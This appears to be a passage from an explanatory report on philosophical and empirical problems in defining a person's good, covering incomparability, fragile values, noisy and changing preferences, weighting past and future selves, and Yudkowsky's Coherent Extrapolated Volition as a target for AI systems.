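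Chang's argument has the same form as the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning similarly exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that the principle about tiny improvements comes close to assuming what Chang wants to prove. These are good objections to the claim that the artists are comparable. But they do not rescue the index, because it needs one artist to be more creative or the two to be equal, and the small-improvement argument had already cast doubt on that.

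A defender of the index can answer that the person doesn't know which career is better. One may be slightly better for her even if she could never find out. Chang replies that people have a special authority over some matters, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them right now. If a choice between desserts can have this structure without any ignorance, a choice between careers might too. This reply is convincing for desserts but weaker for careers, since people often predict their own feelings badly and nobody can try both lives first. Chang adds that people can be certain enough for practical purposes without knowing everything. For example, someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't go back to check.

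The philosopher John Broome suggested instead that "better than" is vague. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and more information about their hair would not settle whether they are bald. Similarly, there might be no fact about whether the career in philosophy is better. Chang objects that people could then reasonably settle the matter arbitrarily, and that this doesn't fit how they approach the hardest choices in their lives. But people may agonise over a choice because so much depends on it, even if both answers are acceptable.

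For someone writing a rule, it matters which of these explanations is right. If people are merely ignorant, a correct index could exist, and research could bring us closer to it. If "better" is vague, many slightly different indexes would be equally acceptable, and the designers could pick any of them as long as they admitted the choice was arbitrary. If Chang is right, any index that always ranks one option above another or ties them will be wrong about some choices, because in those choices neither option is better and the two are not tied.

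A more modest rule could handle all three possibilities by using a range of acceptable weights and recommending one option over another only if it scored higher under every set of weights in the range. In the jobs example, none of the three jobs beats another under all three sets, so the rule would make no recommendation. If the bakery's enjoyment rating rose from 8 to 8.5, it would beat the old bakery under every set, but it still would not beat both other jobs under every set. This is the same pattern as with the pie and the sorbet. The drawback is that the rule gives no advice on many of the choices for which people most want it. Chang thinks that a person in this position can give herself a reason to pursue one option by committing to it. If so, an adviser could not work out the answer before she committed.

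### What happens if the list leaves something out

An index also has to contain the right goals. In 1973 the American philosopher William Frankena listed things that people have considered good for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, self-expression, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky has used the list to argue that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures everything people care about. Frankena's list is short, but each item on it needs a great deal of explanation. For example, a rule that promoted "freedom" would have to distinguish a wide range of good options from forty nearly identical brands of toothpaste.

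Anyone who thinks that even a few of the things people value matter separately from happiness needs more than one target, and has to say how the targets combine. A long list of valued things does not by itself prove that any of them matter separately, because a hedonist can say that people value adventure because they enjoy it, and love because it makes them happy.

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky also argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out just one component could destroy almost everything worthwhile about the future. His best-known example is boredom, people's wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked this one, so it found the best experience and replayed it until the end of time. He thought more than one omission could be this disastrous, but not that every omission would be.

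A small calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose a woman has ten free evenings and ten ways to spend them, scored 10, 9.9, and so on down to 9.1. Doing each of them once scores 95.5. Under a rule with no term for novelty, repeating the best one ten times scores 100, so the rule selects that instead. But if each repetition is really worth half as much to her as the one before, the ten identical evenings are worth only about 20 in total, almost four-fifths less than the ten different ones.

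A hedonist might answer that a rule based on pleasure would take into account that she had stopped enjoying herself. That is true as long as she could still get bored. But if the rule's operators could also change her so that every repetition was as delightful as the first, the rule would require them to do so. People would disagree about whether the result was a disaster or a very good life, and it is the same disagreement they have about the experience machine.

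The AI researcher Katja Grace objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky's example removes a value completely, whereas a machine that learned from data would more likely get it slightly wrong. She compared values to human faces, which could be called fragile in the same sense because a face without a nose looks terrible. Yet AI systems trained on photographs draw convincing faces and hardly ever leave out the nose.

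The ten evenings support her point. Suppose a machine has learned about boredom from examples but badly underestimates it, valuing each repetition at 80 per cent of the one before instead of half. It would score a second go at the best evening at 8, below the 9.1 for the worst of the others, so it would still plan ten different evenings and the woman would be no worse off. In this case the estimate can be very wrong, as long as the machine scores repeated evenings somewhat lower.

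The comparison with faces is less reassuring when a rule is used to search for the best possible outcome. A system that draws faces is meant to produce typical ones, like the photographs it learned from, but a system that looks for the highest-scoring life may settle on one unlike any of its examples. Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human smiles carried the same danger. The danger therefore depends on how hard the system searches for a higher score and how much it can change people's lives, as well as on how accurate the rule's list is.

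In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that the argument for fragility also applies to people. Any two people's values differ in their details, even after long reflection. If a small difference in values is enough to make the future almost worthless, then a future designed entirely by your neighbour could be almost worthless to you. This could mean that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thought, since most people would not expect a kind neighbour's ideal world to be so bad, or that nobody's values are safe to maximise without limit. Everyday life offers little evidence either way, because other people, laws and limited resources prevent anyone from reshaping the world to suit their exact tastes.

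A rule with a single, simple target, such as pleasure or life satisfaction, will go wrong if people have many separate goals. A long and complicated rule might still work. It could include hundreds of goals, account for how loneliness reduces the value of good health, and make no recommendation when different acceptable ways of weighting the goals lead to different results. A machine could learn much of this rule from people's choices, so nobody would have to write it all by hand.

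People with similar lives want different things, which is a harder problem for a long rule. The 2025 study found that weights differed much more within demographic groups than between them, so knowing a woman's age, income and education would not reveal how much she cares about purpose. The rule would have to include a way to learn this from her. Its target would then be whatever she prefers, and it would work only while her preferences were clear and did not change.

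## Which changes of mind are noise and which are real

An advantage of targeting a person's preferences, rather than happiness or a list of goals, is that the designers don't have to decide how much happiness matters compared with purpose or family. Each person decides that for herself. If the woman choosing between the part-time job, the hospice and the bakery ranks the bakery first, the rule helps her open a bakery, even if another job would make her happier.

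She may rank the hospice first next week, perhaps because one of her answers was careless or because she has changed her mind. If we follow a rule of always accepting her newest answer, we will act on slips, but if we dismiss every new answer as a slip, we will hold her to plans she has given up.

### Four ways an answer can change

Some variation is random. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries. At one point the experimenters asked the same question several times in a row and told people they were doing so, yet 71 per cent gave different answers. They did this almost exclusively on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Some may have made mistakes, but *Stochastic choice and preferences*, the original account of the experiment, also considers that people may vary their answers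 on purpose, to hedge or to avoid regret.

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Ten in every hundred patients died around the time of surgery and none during radiation, but more of the surgery patients were alive after five years (34 in every hundred, against 22 for radiation). Eighteen per cent of people chose radiation when the researchers gave the figures as numbers of survivors, compared with 44 per cent when they gave the same figures as numbers of deaths.

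Asking people for a price instead of a choice can have a similar effect. Most people prefer an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 to a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, but many ask a higher price for the second bet when selling it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, in which case neither answer reveals a preference they already had.

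Temptation can also lead people to abandon a plan as the time to act approaches. A smoker who decides on Sunday to quit may light a cigarette on Monday morning and regret it by lunchtime.

Finally, people's values sometimes change. A lawyer who at 25 wanted most to become a partner in his firm may at 45 care more about time with his children. He gives the same answer however anyone words the question, and still gives it after a month's thought.

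### A reversal worked out in numbers

Steep discounting of the future can produce a reversal even if the person's opinion of the options never changes. Suppose a woman with a sore knee can go dancing on Friday, which is worth 6 to her, or rest the knee and play tennis on Sunday, which is worth 10. Suppose also that her present value for something worth *A* that is *D* days away is

*A* / (1 + *D*).

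Psychologists use the term hyperbolic discounting for a pattern in which each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion. For example, if a delay of one day halves the value, moving the reward from seven days away to eight reduces its remaining value by only 11 per cent.

| When she compares them | Dancing on Friday | Tennis on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| A week before the dance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
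| Wednesday | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Friday | 6.00 | 3.33 |

She plans to rest, is torn by Wednesday, and goes dancing. If each day of delay instead reduced an activity's value by a constant 20 per cent, tennis would be worth 6.4 on Friday and dancing 6, and tennis would lead by the same proportion on every earlier day. Bentham's discounting at a rate of interest works this way, so it never reverses her preference.

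If temptation explains her change of mind, that is a reason to side with the plan she made a week ahead, when neither option was close enough to tempt her. But not every pattern like hers comes from temptation. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) studied choices about delayed payments, where researchers usually find hyperbolic discounting. They also gave people problems that needed similar calculations but involved no delay, and the answers followed almost the same pattern. The pattern was stronger among people who answered inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers. Much of the apparent impatience in experiments with money may therefore come from difficulty with the arithmetic. This explanation is less convincing for the woman with the sore knee, because wanting to go dancing doesn't require arithmetic.

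### Choosing between the same patients again

To tell slips from changes of mind, researchers can put the same question to the same people many times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with a moral question in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. People took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each. Every patient had eight listed features, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

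For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers counted how often a person chose the patient they picked less often overall. On average, people did so about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 38 per cent of the time over ten showings. People were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour, and those who took many features into account were less consistent than those who relied on a few.

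This count cannot distinguish wavering from a settled change. Someone who picks patient A six times and then patient B four times gets the same score as someone who goes back and forth. Keswani and colleagues therefore also estimated how each person was deciding. For each session they fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 answers, to find how much weight she gave each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices on 10,000 new pairs, and scored the agreement as

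(*p*_observed − *p*_chance) / (1 − *p*_chance).

If the two models agree on 85 per cent of the pairs, and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is 0.7. A low score suggests that she has changed how she decides.

Splitting people at the median on each measure gave four groups.

| | Steadier method | Less steady method |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 | 49 |
| Less steady answers | 55 | 153 |

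People with steadier answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 55 people with a steadier method but less steady answers kept weighing many features in much the same way, so their inconsistency may have come from choices between nearly equal options. The 153 who were less steady in both method and answers kept shifting weight from one feature to another and answered faster than the 55.

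The method does not completely separate noise from real change. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so someone who answers carelessly will seem to have a different method in each session even if her views stay the same. This may partly explain why the two measures were so closely correlated (0.65).

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. For neural networks each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was less steady on both measures than for the group that was steadier on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person gives her less usual answer a fifth of the time for no reason, even a perfect model of her views will be wrong a fifth of the time. But for the least steady group, the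 predictions also got worse over time in three tests out of four, which random slips alone would not explain.

Even a clear drift can have more than one possible cause. Suppose by the last session a woman looks only at how many years of life each patient would gain. She may have concluded, after hundreds of cases, that drinking and criminal records should not count, or she may be tired and want to finish. Her choices would be the same either way, but a system that gives most weight to her latest answers would represent her well if she had changed her mind and badly if she was just tired.

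Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. That should help, although people do not always describe their reasons accurately. Some of the most consistent people in the study said more features had influenced them than their choices suggested.

These were moral judgements about imaginary strangers, and people might be more or less consistent about what they want for themselves. The sessions also covered little more than a week, too short a time to see most of the changes in priorities that turn an ambitious lawyer into a devoted father.

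### Whether people expect their tastes to change

If people knew how their tastes would develop, a rule could be based on their predictions. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. In one of their studies, 7,130 adults named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. Some then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and others predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. People predicted fewer changes than people a decade older remembered. A study of values, such as the importance of success or security, had a similar result.

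In a smaller study of 170 people, some said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see the band they had loved ten years ago play in the coming week, and their average was $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that people may remember more change than happened. He adds that someone can expect to change without knowing how. If she might become either more outgoing or more shy, her best guess is that she will stay as she is. He also finds the concert comparison unfair, because people know whether their old favourite went on to make bad albums.

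The study of favourites avoids some of these problems, because few people would forget who their best friend was and the question was only whether the answer would be different, not how. But people answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and Quoidbach and colleagues reduced this to two categories for the main analysis, which can hide some of the change people expect. A woman who thinks each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing expects two changes, but with only "same" and "different" to choose from, she would reasonably answer "same" all five times. With the full scale, the effect was still there but only about a third as large.

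Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording people's predictions and later comparing them with what happened. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a long-running survey of 2,390 American adults. Over about nine years, 36 per cent expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 26 per cent expected too much, and 38 per cent were right. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people do not have the illusion, which is to expect too little change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) replied that people still expected too little change on average, and compared them to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although each one keeps moving. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) confirmed that people predicted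 an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and experienced one of 0.97. Busseri and Harris thought it mattered more that younger people expected too much improvement and the oldest expected too much decline.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) is more relevant here, because life satisfaction is not a taste or a value. The study followed 155 students for a year and 203 new graduates for four months. On most measures of values and personality, people changed more than they had predicted, largely because they had not expected any of their scores to fall.

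Noise could explain part of this gap too. If a person's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, she will appear to have changed even if she has not. Her prediction contains less of this variation because she makes it when she rates her current self. Molouki and colleagues found the usual pattern on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire, which gives steadier results over two weeks than the five-item version they also used.

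People do expect some changes. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, found that students thought they would become calmer and more self-disciplined over the next ten years, though not more open to new experiences. People probably do underestimate how much their tastes and values will change, but by less than the first studies suggested. Anyone who acts for decades on what a 25-year-old says she wants will probably need to ask her again sooner than she expects.

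### Preferences about preferences

A rule might rely on a person's own view of which of her preferences to trust. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. The second want is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about his own preferences. A rule that gave it priority would help him give up the drug. Under the same rule, the woman with the sore knee should stay at home on Friday if she wished she were less easily tempted.

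People's doubts about their own choices can also be a sign of error. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes in choices between earlier and later rewards were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient.

But sometimes the second-order preference is the mistake. A gay man brought up to think his feelings are sinful may wish he did not have them, and years later be glad nobody helped him get rid of them. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt's addict seems right to reject his craving, but that may be because the drug is ruining his life, not because his wish to be free of it is second-order.

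Second-order preferences help even less with random variation. Someone who gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday may want to be consistent, but that desire doesn't determine which answer she should keep. And if people vary their choices between lotteries on purpose, they may not want to stop.

When a person's values change, their second-order preferences (what they want to want) often change too. At 25, a lawyer wants to become a partner and would be horrified to learn that he will one day stop caring about it. At 45, he is glad he stopped caring. He approves of what he wants at both ages, so his approval cannot show whether he has learned what matters to him or lost sight of it. A man who gave up all his friends because a sect persuaded him to may be just as glad that he changed.

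## Whose preferences count when a person changes

The lawyer who wanted a partnership at 25 and more time with his children at 45 had really changed his values. To judge how well his life goes, a desire theorist has to say which of these desires count. This is harder when someone faces a decision that will affect what they want later.

In one of Bykvist's two examples, a philosopher has to choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and she will come to prefer whichever she chooses. In the other, an unmarried woman is deciding whether to marry and will regret either choice. If she marries, she will become such a perfectionist about marriage that she will wish she had stayed single. If she stays single, her standards will be more relaxed and she will wish she had married.

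The philosopher will be content whatever she does, while the unmarried woman will have regrets either way. Neither can tell which life is better for her by asking which she would prefer, because the answer depends on her choice. People who think some lives are objectively better than others may have the same difficulty. If they regard music and philosophy as equally worthwhile and want the philosopher's preferences to break the tie, they still have to say which of her preferences count.

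### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid. Each row is a life the person might lead, and its numbers show how she would feel about each life if she led the one in that row. A positive number means she favours a life, zero means she is neutral, and a negative number means she is against it. The philosopher's grid might look like this.

| | Academic life | Life as a fiddler |
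|---|---|---|
| If she goes to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she goes to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

The −2 is how she would rate being a fiddler if she were an Oxford academic. In each row, she gives the higher rating to the life she is leading. The unmarried woman would prefer whichever life she isn't leading. If she stays single, she might rate single life at −2 and marriage at 0, and if she marries, she might rate single life at 8 and marriage at 6.

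So far, the only problem is that it is unclear which life is better. Bykvist then rearranges the numbers to produce a contradiction. He does not say what the two lives are, but they could again be staying single and marrying.

| | Single life | Married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

This follows the same pattern as the earlier example of the woman who would rate a childless life higher whether or not she had children. The argument starts from two principles that a desire theorist would normally accept.

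1. A life is good for a person if, and only if, she would be in favour of it while leading it.
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, that life is better for her.
3. While single, she would be neutral about single life. By the first principle, single life is not good for her.
4. While married, she would be in favour of married life. By the first principle, married life is good for her.
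5. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. So single life is not better for her than married life.
6. But she would prefer single life whether she was single or married. By the second principle, single life *is* better for her.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so we have to give up one of the principles. The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and the difference between favouring a life and being neutral about it, so it does not require exact measurement.

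Bykvist gives up the second principle. He judges each life by how the person would regard it while leading it, so he compares only the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In the last table these are 0 for single life and 6 for marriage, so marriage is better for her. By the same comparison, the philosopher should become a fiddler (8 to 0), and the woman who would regret either choice should marry (6 to −2).

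Bykvist defends recommending a marriage that she will wish she had avoided, on the grounds that the 6 is her attitude to her married life as a whole and so already takes any regret into account. He also gives an example that makes the second principle look much less attractive. Suppose a woman would loathe everything if she led one life, rating both lives at −20, and would love everything if she led the other, rating both at 20. She would never prefer either life to the other, so someone who looks only at preferences has to call them equally good, although she would hate one and love the other.

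With three lives, the second principle can produce a circular ranking. Suppose someone leading life A would rank the lives C, A, B, someone leading B would rank them A, B, C, and someone leading C would rank them B, C, A. Each ranking is consistent. But people leading A or B would rank A above B, those leading B or C would rank B above C, and those leading C or A would rank C above A. The principle therefore implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

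In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives a lighter example with the same structure as the contradiction. A cafeteria offers two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat lemon sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you eat chocolate ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. But it is clearly better to have the sorbet and love it than to have the ice cream and hate it.

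These examples make a good case for the diagonal. But a helper who followed it as a fixed rule would sometimes steer a woman into marriage even though she would prefer being single whether or not she married. Designers who chose to satisfy preferences so that people could decide for themselves may not have expected this.

### When the change happens within one life

In Bykvist's grid, a person's attitudes never change again once she has chosen a life, but in most lives they do. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants adventure when young and a quiet life when old, and who gets both at the right time. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) applies the diagonal to such cases too. On this view, how good someone's youth is for her depends on how she feels about it while she is young, not at seventy.

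Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, thinks this ignores too much. Her version of Nagel's example uses these numbers.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes when young | 10 | −5 |
| Her attitudes when old | −3 | 7 |

There are three ways to score the two periods.

| Attitudes counted | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has during the period, about both periods (rows) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
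| Those she has about the period, at both ages (columns) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
| Those she has about the period, during it (diagonal) | 10 | 7 |

Moreno argues that the rows and the columns are for answering different questions, both worth asking. Suppose the woman gets a watch and a ring when she is young and keeps them all her life. At first she loves the watch and dislikes the ring, and later the reverse is true. We add along a row to find how well her possessions suit her at twenty, and down a column to find how good the ring was for her over her whole life. In the same way, the row totals show how well off she is during each period, and the column totals show how good each period is for her. A friend who wanted to visit when she most needed comfort should use the rows, while someone deciding whether an extra period would improve her life should use the columns. Both methods give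 the same total of 9 for her whole life.

Bykvist has a counterexample to each method. Suppose a woman, when young, rates her youth at −2 and her old age at 2, and when old rates them at −4 and 4. The ratings she makes at each age add up to zero, so the method that adds these implies she is no better off in old age, although she disliked her life when she was young and likes it now. Suppose instead that she rates the two periods at −2 and −4 when young, and at 2 and 4 when old. Then the two ratings of each period add up to zero, so the method that adds those also implies she is no better off.

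According to Moreno, these examples mislead us because many of our attitudes to other times are only hypothetical. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them later. When she rates having grapes in old age highly, she probably means that she would enjoy them if she had them now. She doesn't care what she eats at seventy. If all attitudes across time are like this, only the diagonal matters, meaning her attitude at each time to her life at that time. But if she does care about other times in her life, hope for a better future may make her youth bearable, and the memory of a bad youth may spoil her old age. In that case it is less clear that she is better off in old age.

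This explains well why the diagonal seems right for grapes and less so for adventure. But the row method also has the odd implication that if a woman of twenty strongly opposes a quiet old age, living quietly at seventy makes her worse off at twenty, even if at twenty she confidently expects a life of adventure to the end. Bykvist avoids this result because, as Moreno reports, he allows that getting what one wants for another time of life may make the life as a whole better without making any particular period better.

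### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a kind of committee, whose members are her past, present and future selves. When she makes a decision, her present self acts on behalf of them all. To score an option, she takes the utility that each self would give to the life resulting from that option, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds the results:

*U*(life) = α₁*U*₁(life) + α₂*U*₂(life) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(life),

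where the weights α add up to 1. If she isn't sure what an option will lead to, she averages these scores using her present estimates of the probabilities. The future selves differ from option to option, and a self who would exist only if she chose one job has no say about the other.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation for her local council. She would currently find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for independence. But she knows that people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and that as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. The utilities below are Pettigrew's. The two sets of weights were added for this report, and Aneri's past selves get no weight.

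| | Present self | Later self | Score, weights 80/20 | Score, weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | **6.5** |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |

Which job Aneri should take depends on the weights, even though nobody disputes the facts about the two jobs or how she would feel about them. She should choose conservation if her present self has more than 5/7 of the weight (about 71 per cent), and join the police if it has less.

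Giving all the weight to the later self would favour the police, for much the same reason that Bykvist favours the diagonal. Pettigrew objects that Aneri would hardly count as valuing independence if she were willing to drop it whenever different values would be easier to satisfy. The same rule would also let a helper who could change her values choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew also describes a writer who badly wants to have finished a novel while she is working on it, takes little pleasure in the work, and will stop caring once the book is done. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet writing the book does not seem irrational. On the other hand, someone who gave all the weight to her present self could never have a reason to outgrow her present values.

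Philosophers disagree about whether a person's past preferences should count. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to consider what one wanted ten years ago when deciding what to do now. Pettigrew disagrees, at least in some cases. He imagines a woman who spent years practising music and studying hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. She owes her university place to her younger self's sacrifices, so he thinks she may reasonably give that self's wishes some weight, much as she might consider the wishes of a grandmother who had put her own interests aside to teach her.

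Pettigrew thinks a lifelong atheist's request for a priest on his deathbed is probably not another case where past values should count, though it seems like one. If the man is acting out of terror and still holds his old values, his *present* values already count against calling the priest. If he has really converted, he may call one.

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on how much weight a person gives each of their past, present and future selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories, beliefs and values, but he does not require it. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* shows why this leaves people with little guidance. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself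 and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his present self is closer to his present values than his retired self will be. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits.

Burri suggests that Fernanda's later values might deserve more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's method allows this, as it allows nearly any set of weights. But a rule that weighted values this way would no longer just serve people's preferences. Its designers would have to judge which of a person's values were better, and they had turned to preferences partly to avoid such judgements.

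### Are the numbers on the same scale?

Averaging also requires Aneri's present and later utilities to be on the same scale, so that a 5 means the same for both selves. If her later enthusiasm for police work were worth only 6 on her present scale, police work would score 4.5 with equal weights, less than conservation.

The usual way to put numbers on preferences is to ask people about gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. If a person would be equally happy with a quiet holiday for certain or with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the holiday gets 7.5. The answers show how far apart a person's outcomes are, relative to each other, at one time. But the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the method does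 not make numbers from two times comparable.

One could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, at every age. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of everything in his life by imagining a worse outcome. Suppose a lemon ice cream is halfway between his worst and best outcomes, so it scores 0.5. If he then imagines an outcome twice as far below the best as the old worst one, the ice cream rises to 0.75, though he likes it no more than before.

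His own suggestion is to compare changes. Suppose that, on Aneri's present scale, police work is worth 3, conservation is worth 5 and unemployment is worth −2. After some years in the police, she might judge that police work has risen in value by as much as the old gap between unemployment and conservation. That gap is 7, so police work is now worth 10 on the old scale. One more judgement like this about a different outcome is enough to line up the two scales.

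People can probably make such comparisons roughly if they remember accurately how they used to feel. But Aneri needs the numbers before she chooses, when the self who could make the comparison does not exist yet. She or her adviser would have to guess, and a wrong guess could change the answer.

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, further objects that measuring utility with gambles assumes a chance of something is valuable only because of what one might get. But for mountaineers, danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile, and a perfectly safe climb would be a different experience. Randell thinks the same is true of some decisions that change a person's life, such as becoming a teacher in a school where many of the staff have grown cynical. A teacher who keeps her ideals there can be proud of it because she might have lost them.

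### Experiences that people can't value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a more basic doubt about whether people can know these numbers. In a 2014 book she described "transformative experiences", which teach a person what something is like when she could not have learned it otherwise, and also change what she cares about. Tasting durian, a fruit with a very unusual flavour, does only the first, while having a child may do both. A woman can read about parenthood and look after her friends' children, but according to Paul she may not be able to know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one. If so, she cannot work out how much she will value it, and so cannot use the standard theory of rational choice to decide whether to have a child.

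Paul's suggestion is that she should ask a different question, which is whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like. Pettigrew doubts that this helps, because the value of discovery is only one of the things that make parenthood good or bad for her. He proposes treating her own future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about, like the weather. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3 and 30 per cent value it at −12. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, the expected value is

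0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If a life without children is worth 0 to her, she should not have them, though the margin is narrow. But if the unhappy group were 20 per cent and the middle group 70 per cent, the result would be +0.7 and she should have them.

Paul objects that someone who decides like this lets facts about other people settle who she will become, so the decision is not authentically her own. Pettigrew replies that she consults the figures only because they are evidence about *her*. This seems right, and it fits the finding that another woman's experience of a speed date predicted enjoyment better than the man's profile did. The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a more practical worry, which is that everyone belongs to many groups. The figures for all parents may differ from those for parents of her age, or for parents who hesitated as long as she did, and she may be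 unable to tell which group she most resembles.

The diagonal requires only that a person have an attitude to the life she is leading, so Bykvist can compare two periods of her life even if in one she could not imagine the other. A small child has no opinion about adult life, and an adult may have forgotten being small, but both have feelings about their lives at the time. This explains how one period can be better for her than another, but it does not help someone who has to choose before she knows how she will feel. Even if Aneri knew exactly how she would feel, she could not tell from that how much weight to give those feelings.

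### Would fully informed selves agree?

Many desire theorists would say that all these examples use the wrong preferences. These theorists count only ideal preferences, roughly those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. If every possible version of the philosopher had the same ideal preferences, it would not matter which version we asked.

Bykvist accepts that information would remove some disagreements. Suppose a bachelor wants to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards. When he learns that he won't, he loses interest, and he now agrees with the married man he would have become. But people's ideals are not usually conditional in this way. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred may think it would be valuable even if he stopped wanting it. Likewise, a woman who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if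 she will no longer care about honesty by then. Telling her that she would be a contented liar gives her no reason to change her mind.

Two versions of the same person can disagree even if both are fully informed and reason perfectly, because what someone would want with full information depends partly on their character, and the two lives would have given them different characters. A theory could define ideal preferences so that the two versions must agree, for example as the preferences of someone who cares only about what is objectively valuable. But then the objective values alone determine what is good for the person, and the theory becomes much closer to an objective list.

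Yudkowsky (2004) made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as a goal for an extremely powerful AI system. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew better.

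The AI would try to predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured longer together. It would act only where the resulting wishes largely agreed. Wishing to be a different sort of person can matter as much as knowing more. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would be horrified by the killing if he were. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

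Yudkowsky anticipated that a person's extrapolated wishes might not give a single answer. He used "spread" for cases where the result is unpredictable, such as when it depends on a choice the person hasn't made yet. He used "muddle" for conflicts such as wanting a banana if you don't have one and not wanting it if you do, which is a smaller version of the unmarried woman's problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once. But if he came from an isolated island and had to decide how to design an AI, he would need years of education, and Yudkowsky expected different possible Freds to finish it with different designs.

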